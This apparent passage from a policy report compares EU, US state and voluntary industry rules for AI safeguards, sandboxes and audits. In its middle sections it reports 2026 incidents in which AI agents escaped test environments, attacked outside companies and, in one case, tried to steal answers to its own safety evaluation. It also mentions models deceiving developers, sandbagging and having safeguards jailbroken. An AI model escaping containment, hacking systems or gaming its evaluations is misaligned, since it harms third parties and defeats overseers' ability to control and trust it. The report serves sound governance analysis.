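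Company A must then defend its choice in writing. Measure 7.2 requires a Model Report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.3 requires the company to describe every safety measure, its limitations, and how the measures together satisfy Measure 5.1. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. The AI Office would therefore learn that refusal training was the only safeguard keeping the public from those abilities. It could ask why Company A had no filter when its competitors did, but, as with the hiring tool, it could base its argument only on open-ended terms.

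If Company B let people download its model, its advantage would mostly disappear. As with a downloaded image generator, users could leave out the filter. They could also train the refusals away without anyone vetting the users first. Measure 5.1 requires providers to take account of how they release a model, so Company B couldn't rely on its old test results.

### Who checks the safeguards

A provider must send the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but the office doesn't have to approve the report before the launch. A provider acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter version without delay. For its most capable models, it must generally send an update at least every six months. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office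 can ask for more. The samples let officials check whether the testers seriously tried to break the safeguards, but the officials don't run the tests themselves.

Outside evaluators provide a more direct check. Appendix 3.5 requires independent experts, as well as the provider's own staff, to test the model with enough access and time. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks. The provider chooses the evaluators and explains the choice in its report. The evaluators can't depend on the provider financially or let it control their conclusions.

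A provider can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must not pose any materially different danger. But the reference model can predate the Code, so it may never have gone through the Code's full assessment.

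After release, providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures. Providers generally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. For security measures, the chapter calls for outside reviews only where the provider's internal expertise is inadequate.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to check models itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it can first demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate the model directly. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. An official could therefore try to get the dangerous instructions out of Company A's model. Some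 safeguards lie outside the model, so the Commission can't test them through access to the model alone. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* describes draft procedural rules that also covered the infrastructure hosting the model, where a sandbox would be.

The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same ceiling on fines as the high-risk rules. The fines apply to providers that breach the rules intentionally or negligently, or that refuse to provide information or access.

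Staffing may limit how often the Commission uses these powers. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The chapter's chairs had called for 100 people in the safety unit alone.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Incidents at three AI developers soon gave these powers their first test. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

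On 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, announced that the AI Office had begun sending formal requests for information. She didn't name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

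The Code does not address that question explicitly. Its clause on sandboxes is about a model copying its own weights, but a model can attack another company's servers without moving its weights. The eight examples in Measure 5.1 don't mention containing a model during tests either. The more general commitments do apply. Every signatory must assess the risks of loss of control and of large-scale cyberattacks, and may continue developing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. When a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the provider must send an initial report within five days of learning of the model's role. The Code therefore requires signatories to deal with the danger, but they must work out for themselves that this calls for a secure test environment.

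Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

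### Whether the Act covers testing

Both companies may be able to argue that the Act didn't apply. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting the agent into service.

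An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and its breach also affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why regulators would want the power, but it doesn't show that the Act grants it. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether the provider has placed the model on the market or put it into service, and it isn't clear that a provider has done either when a model breaks out by itself. The exemption doesn't apply to "testing in real world conditions", but elsewhere the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it doesn't easily cover an accident.

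Article 55 gives the Commission a somewhat better argument, because it covers risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. That word would add little if the rules covered nothing before release. One way to reconcile the two articles is to read the duty as beginning at release but also covering how the provider handled risks during development. The Commission could then examine the testing of a model that later went on sale, but not of one that the company abandoned.

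The exemption may also end before a public launch. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that Article 2(8) applies only before any deployment, internal or external. On this reading, if a company's engineers were already using a model in their daily work, later tests would fall under the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports part of this argument by excluding models with systemic risk from an exception for purely internal use. The outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore depend on what else they were using the models for when the breaches happened.

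If the Act starts to apply only when an escaped model affects the EU market, the Commission can act only after a sandbox has failed to contain the model. Two companies could run equally weak sandboxes, and only the one whose model escaped would face an investigation, though the threat of a fine might still push both to improve. Under Apollo Research's reading, the Commission could inspect the sandbox as soon as a company began using the model internally.

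## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws for developers of the most capable AI models, and much of the wording is identical. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) rewrote that state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match SB 53, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect on the same day, but its main duties start a year later.

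The main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (ten times the EU's threshold) and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws address only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. All three laws explicitly cover models that a company uses only internally, while the EU Act's coverage of such models is open to argument.

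### A duty to follow one's own document

Each large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If a developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a fine. With each new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the steps it took under the framework. It must also report serious incidents to the state.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks". California and Illinois require it to say how the developer "approaches" this, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. None of the laws names a filter, a sandbox, refusal training or any other safeguard against dangerous behaviour. They define a framework as "technical and organizational protocols", and because training a model is technical,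 a company could rely on refusal training alone.

The clause on model weights is a little narrower, because it covers only cybersecurity, which doesn't include training a model to behave well. The framework must describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. But the clause doesn't mention encryption or describe an attacker, while the EU's Code of Practice specifies both.

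So the strength of a company's legal duty depends on what it chose to write in its framework. Suppose two developers have the same filter, which in testing stops 93 of every 100 dangerous answers. In its framework, the first developer promises "appropriate mitigations" for high-risk models. The second promises not to release such a model until its filter stops at least 95 of every 100. If both release their models, only the second has violated its framework. The first could even remove its filter and rely on refusal training, and the attorney general would have to argue that this was not "appropriate".

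The second developer's lawyers would probably suggest replacing the number with the word "appropriate", which the laws allow. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change.

The fines alone are unlikely to make companies write much vaguer promises. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and less for the others. Being caught in a breach might hurt a company's reputation more than the fine hurts its finances. A company may also want to make exact promises to win over customers or its own researchers. Still, companies gain nothing under these laws by making precise promises, and they take on more legal risk.

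The laws put some limit on how vague a framework can be. The attorney general can fine a company for failing to publish a "compliant document", and a framework that merely promised to act appropriately would hardly describe how the company does anything. That argument is easier to make in New York, where the law requires companies to describe their approach "in detail". The state's new AI office can issue rules to implement the act and could perhaps define how much detail is enough. But a company could still comply by writing ten detailed pages about refusal training.

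An early dispute under SB 53 was about the wording of a framework, and an exact clause would have settled it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from doing things such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but called the framework's wording "ambiguous", and pointed to its safety report for the model, which interpreted the requirement more narrowly.

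In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, described in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the Midas Project said it had not done so for its Astra models. This allegation is easier to check than the first because it is about whether OpenAI published a document. But the Midas Project can't take either complaint to court under SB 53, since only the attorney general can sue for the fines.

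### False statements and whistleblowers

All three laws ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, and whether a large developer follows its framework. The ban also covers statements made outside the framework, so a developer with a vague framework would break the law if it falsely announced that it screened every answer, even if it had never promised a filter. But the laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and an ambiguous framework makes that defence easier.

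Publication helps outsiders catch broken promises, as the Midas Project tried to do. Companies can redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. A company will often have a good reason to hide exactly how a filter works, because the details would help people get around it, so the public may see less about the most important safeguards than about others.

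Whistleblowers can fill some of that gap. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The second ground matters because an employee may know that a safeguard is weak even when the framework is too vague for the company to have broken it. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53's final amendments, lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, so an outside tester who found the same weakness would not be protected. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

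### What the earlier bills required

Both California and New York had first passed stronger bills. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to build "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. They would have had to be able to stop the training, the model and every copy under their control. This shutdown capability is technical enforcement, but like the EU's stop button, it helps only after somebody notices a problem. It also can't stop copies that other people have downloaded.

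SB 1047 also required "reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. These terms are as open-ended as those in the EU Act, and refusal training might have satisfied them for some models. But a court would have decided which safeguards were appropriate, regardless of what the company had promised. In judging reasonable care, the court could have considered whether the company's safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similar models. A company that relied on refusal training alone while its competitors also used filters would have found it harder to show reasonable care.

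The bill also addressed vague promises by requiring a developer to state its protocol's requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. A promise of "appropriate mitigations" would surely have failed that test. The second developer's promise of 95 in 100 would have passed, although the bill didn't set a minimum for the number.

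In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered models according to their size and cost. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large ones. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He didn't mention the shutdown switch.

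SB 53 keeps the vetoed bill's threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, so Newsom's objection about leaving out small, specialised models still applies. Its larger change is that the standards are much less stringent. That fits the other half of his complaint, since a reporting duty is less of a burden on the developer of a large model that does something harmless. But Newsom didn't explain in his veto message why a law limited to the largest developers should let them choose their own safeguards.

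New York's RAISE bill, as legislators passed it in June 2025, required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and banned releasing a model that would create such a risk. The attorney general could have asked a court to block a release and sought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the bill.

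Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote her complaint that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was a fair criticism of words like "appropriate" and "unreasonable". The amendment removed the duty and required companies to describe their own safeguards under standard headings. Legislators could instead have answered the criticism by specifying the safeguards or the acceptable level of risk. Berman and Oberfield also report aggressive lobbying by technology companies.

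According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul's opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, and legislators negotiated a few changes back in, including "handles" in place of "approaches", the added word "detail" and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The release ban was dropped. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum fines fell to a tenth of their earlier level. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

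New York and Illinois still bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state, but only if they haven't filed a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contact people, and has nothing to do with whether the model is safe.

### Incident reports and audits

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
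| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Required outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Could refusal training alone meet the mitigation clause? | Yes, if the framework promises no more | Yes, if described in detail | Yes, if the framework promises no more |

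All three states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of that definition. In a letter to OpenAI published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), several state attorneys general describe a multi-day intrusion in which OpenAI's agent tried to steal the answers to its own safety evaluation.

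Under the enacted laws, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic damage. The only other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could argue that a model breaking into another company's servers to cheat on a test doesn't meet all of those conditions.

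SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill both had a category for the "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls, if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. An agent's escape from its test environment fits that description much better. Legislators dropped the category, which made it less likely that a state would learn of a failed safeguard before the failure hurt anyone.

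Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the requirement as the first in any state. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 so that there would be enough auditors, but the enacted law doesn't require them.

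The Illinois auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. In auditing, internal controls are the procedures that make sure staff do what the company has decided, not safeguards on a model. The law's own example is whether senior people have the responsibility and power to carry out the framework. The text does not expressly require the auditor to test a safeguard by attacking it.

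The framework could still make testing necessary. If a company promises that its filter will stop 95% of dangerous answers, an auditor can't confirm compliance without at least examining test results, and a careful auditor would want to repeat some of the tests. The law grants access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, though it doesn't mention access to the model. If the company promises only "appropriate mitigations", the auditor has no figure to test against and would confirm only that the company has a process and follows it.

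The law makes a superficial audit easier to spot. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the information it reviewed, and the company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. The company can't tie the auditor's fee to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. But the company chooses the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again the following year has some reason to be lenient.

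### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first major court case over the Hugging Face breach doesn't depend on any promise in a framework. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

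*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly testing models without the safeguards and monitoring "necessary to adequately protect the public". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further accusation that the company stonewalled state investigators. The court has yet to rule on these allegations.

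Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a claim of public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms or endangers the community. Under such a claim, Attorney General Bonta can argue that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate even if the company kept every promise in its framework. SB 53 allows this because its duties add to those under other laws. The suit could therefore impose the kind of outside standard that SB 1047 would have created, though only after an incident, and with a judge or jury deciding what "adequately" means.

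### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law can override state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation but removed it from that year's budget law, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). In an executive order on 11 December 2025, President Trump warned states that they risked lawsuits if they regulated AI. Later that month, Berman and Oberfield wrote that it was an open question whether such suits could succeed. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order. Illinois passed its law in 2026.

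The state laws already let federal rules replace some of their requirements. Each lets a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, if the state has designated the federal standard as at least substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include comparable audits. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency.

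If Congress overrode these laws without replacing them, developers could keep publishing frameworks, as several did before any state required it. But they could break the promises in those frameworks without risking a fine under these laws. None of the three laws requires a specific safeguard, so overriding them would not end any requirement to use one.

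## Joint industry commitments since 2023

Companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish safety frameworks, which no state yet required. This was one of a series of joint pledges that began at the White House in July 2023 and included another made there in September 2026. All the pledges are voluntary, and none sets a penalty for a company that breaks it.

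### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The third commitment is the most specific about safeguards. Its heading commits companies only to "invest in" protecting unreleased model weights, but in the text below it they agree to limit access to the weights "to those whose job function requires it", run "a robust insider threat detection program", and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

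The access limit is technical enforcement, because an employee without permission can't copy the weights. An inspector could check it by asking whether each person on the access list needs the weights for their job. The detection program is monitoring, and it has to be consistent with the way the company protects its most valuable trade secrets. A company that is careless with its secrets could therefore be just as careless with its weights.

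The main commitment on misuse is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Companies agree to give "significant attention" to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, among other risks. But the 2023 text doesn't specify how companies should respond to the results. If testers got instructions for a nerve agent out of a model in 30 of 100 attempts, the company could still release the model after reporting the test. The text mentions making models more robust against misuse only as a subject for research. It doesn't ask for refusal training or filters, and it is much less exact about misuse than about model weights.

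The commitments also covered less than they seemed to. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last only until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" took effect. California's SB 53 now covers weight security and public reporting, so a company might argue that some of its pledges have lapsed. That argument is weak for subjects SB 53 doesn't cover, such as labelling AI-generated images.

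### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed commitments in Seoul, including xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the White House commitments in shorter form. Companies again promise to "invest in" safeguards for unreleased weights, but the text omits the earlier lines about job functions and secure environments.

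The new part commits each company to setting thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and to explaining how it will stay within them. Possible measures include "modifying system behaviours and implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights".

"Modifying system behaviours" could mean training a model to refuse, adding a line to its system prompt, or adding a filter, since an AI system can include the software around the model. The half about weights is a little more exact because it states what the company has to protect and that the controls should be "robust", but it doesn't name a measure or describe an attacker. Both halves are examples, since they follow the words "such as".

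In the strongest of the Seoul commitments, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. This rule is performance-based and demanding on paper, but each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether its model stays below them. A company that relied on refusal training alone could keep the promise by concluding that the remaining risk was tolerable.

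### How a company can keep its word with weak safeguards

| Pledge | What the company promises | How it could comply with a weak safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 1 | Red-teaming | Find serious weaknesses and release the model anyway |
| White House, 3 | Access to weights only for those whose job requires it | Write the requirement into hundreds of job descriptions |
| White House, 3 | Insider threat detection | Detect a theft after the file has left the building |
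| Seoul, III | An account of its mitigations, "such as modifying system behaviours" | Describe refusal training and nothing else |
| Seoul, IV | No release if risks exceed its thresholds | Set the thresholds high |
| Seoul, V | To "continually invest" in assessing and reducing risk | Spend a little every year |

A company keeps a promise to publish a policy by publishing one, whatever it contains, and a promise to invest in safeguards by spending money on them. Suppose one company hires an analyst to look for unusual copying of its model weights from Monday to Friday. An employee who copies the weights on a Saturday has two days before the analyst could notice. Another company sets its storage system to block any copy until a second person approves it. This might cost less than the analyst's salary, and it would also work at weekends. Both companies could truthfully report that they had invested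 in insider threat safeguards.

Companies have been slow even to publish their frameworks, which were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. If that count was complete, several of the original 16 companies were at least nine months late. They also report that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time, so a company can easily have a published framework and safeguards that often fail.

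These voluntary commitments still have some value. Outsiders can hold a company to a framework it has published, and SB 53 later legally required companies to follow their own frameworks. The White House called the 2023 commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules.

### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on those commitments. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scores all 16 companies on what each had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year later than the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

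Two researchers independently scored every company and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores before discussing them. Some of the disagreement came from uneven documentation, but Wang and colleagues also blame the commitments' vague wording. If two people who have studied a commitment closely can't agree on whether a company has kept it, a regulator would also struggle to decide.

Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, which the paper gives as 17% in its summary and 23% in its results. The figures differ because Palantir counts as zero in the lower one but gets full marks in the detailed scores for not developing frontier models. Of the other companies, ten scored zero, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored highest, each meeting two of the three indicators.

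Companies did worst on the most exact commitment. This may be because the study scored public disclosure, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. Anthropic lost a point because its policy described tools for managing access without specifically mentioning access to weights, which is very little evidence of who could open the files. A zero can mean either that a company has no safeguard or that it hasn't described one.

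High scores need equally careful interpretation. The best average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and audio, largely because companies that made neither got full marks automatically. None of the 30 indicators measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests or whether a filter blocks the answers, because the commitments didn't include either safeguard, so a company could get a perfect score without either one.

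The study includes no company responses to its scores. OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* before the Paris summit but after the study's cutoff date. The study had not given OpenAI the point for detecting insider threats. In the update, OpenAI reports "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". This statement is close to the wording of the original pledge and doesn't describe a detection program, so it might not have earned the point. OpenAI also lists refusals, usage policies and monitoring as ways to reduce risk, without saying how much each contributes.

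An earlier promise was much easier to check. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Reporters could establish this by finding out whether the institute had access. OpenAI later reported that the American and British institutes had evaluated its o1 models.

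A company that has kept a pledge is not obliged to continue keeping it. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

### New Delhi and the 2026 accord

The summit in New Delhi in February 2026 produced two new pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Indian developers took part, according to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory*. Neither pledge is about safeguards, although Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls them safety commitments. According to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), companies will help governments understand how people use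 AI, for instance at work, and will test models in more languages and cultural settings. Testing in more languages could expose some weak safeguards, since people have got around refusals by switching language. The pledges don't renew or replace what companies promised in Seoul.

The closest successor to the 2023 commitments is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. President Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

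*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits. Companies promise controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models (alignment means whether a model does what its developer intends). They also promise to give oversight staff enough power to "ensure models do not hack" or improperly access technical systems.

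"Ensure" is much stronger than "invest in", and a promise that models won't hack describes a result. But a company could claim to pursue that result through training alone, without cutting off the model's network access during tests.

The 2026 accord's bigger change is that it calls for outside assessment and for an independent committee of each company's board to review reports on the company's controls. Wang and colleagues point out that the 2023 commitments had no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept them. In Seoul, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" they involved outsiders. As with the Illinois audits, the value of the new assessments will depend largely on whether the auditors test the safeguards themselves.

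Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the administration was considering whether to give it legal force, though Duball notes that Trump still opposed federal legislation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

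Two other plans could add outside checks. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed the body, basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. If it had similar powers, it could punish a member for a weak safeguard, which nobody can do under the accord. The second plan comes from a June 2026 executive order, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for giving the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises the secrecy around that framework.

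### Whether a broken pledge counts as deception

A voluntary pledge can have legal consequences if it misleads people. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long applied the ban to companies that break their privacy promises. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled FTC charges over its claim that messages disappeared, even though recipients had several easy ways to save them.

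The FTC could try the same argument against an AI developer, but the wording of most pledges would make it hard to win. The agency would have to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. A promise to "invest in" safeguards is false only if the company spent practically nothing. The 2023 promise of an insider threat detection program would make a better case, because a company either has one or doesn't, and a business that trusts a developer with its data might well care whether it does. Even if the FTC won, it generally couldn't fine the company for a first offence of this kind, but it would get an order and could seek fines if the company broke it.

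The FTC may not be keen to act on broken promises. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, and Duball notes that he did not name the FTC. This is only weak evidence of the FTC's reluctance, because Trump was talking about bad actors rather than companies that break their promises, and it doesn't change the FTC's powers.

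State law offers a more direct route, because California's attorney general can enforce SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk without showing that any customer relied on them. A developer that said it had kept its pledge on insider threats, when it had no insider-threat program, might well be in breach. A developer that broke the pledge and said nothing would be harder to punish. Investors could also sue over misleading statements once a developer sells shares to the public, which Anthropic was preparing to do in September 2026.

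Unlike researchers who score public documents, regulators can demand private ones. The FTC or a state attorney general could find out whether a company that scored zero on weight security had no safeguards or had not disclosed them.

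## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework in December 2023, before the Seoul pledges called for one, and replaced it in April 2025 with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The document covers only "severe harm", meaning a disaster that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law sets a far lower threshold, so a disaster could count as catastrophic under the law but fall outside the framework.

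OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability in its models: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including research on the system itself). It chose them because the harm they could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It also studies other abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself or deliberately underperform in safety tests, but has set no capability thresholds for them.

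Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger considerably worse, for example by helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a novel pathogen as deadly as the worst known ones. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

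Testers measure these abilities on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so refusal training can't make a dangerous model look harmless. If a model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the plausible ways the harm could happen and match each with safeguards. For each safeguard, they choose a way to measure how well it works and a level it must reach. This makes the rule performance-based, but the framework contains no figures for those levels.

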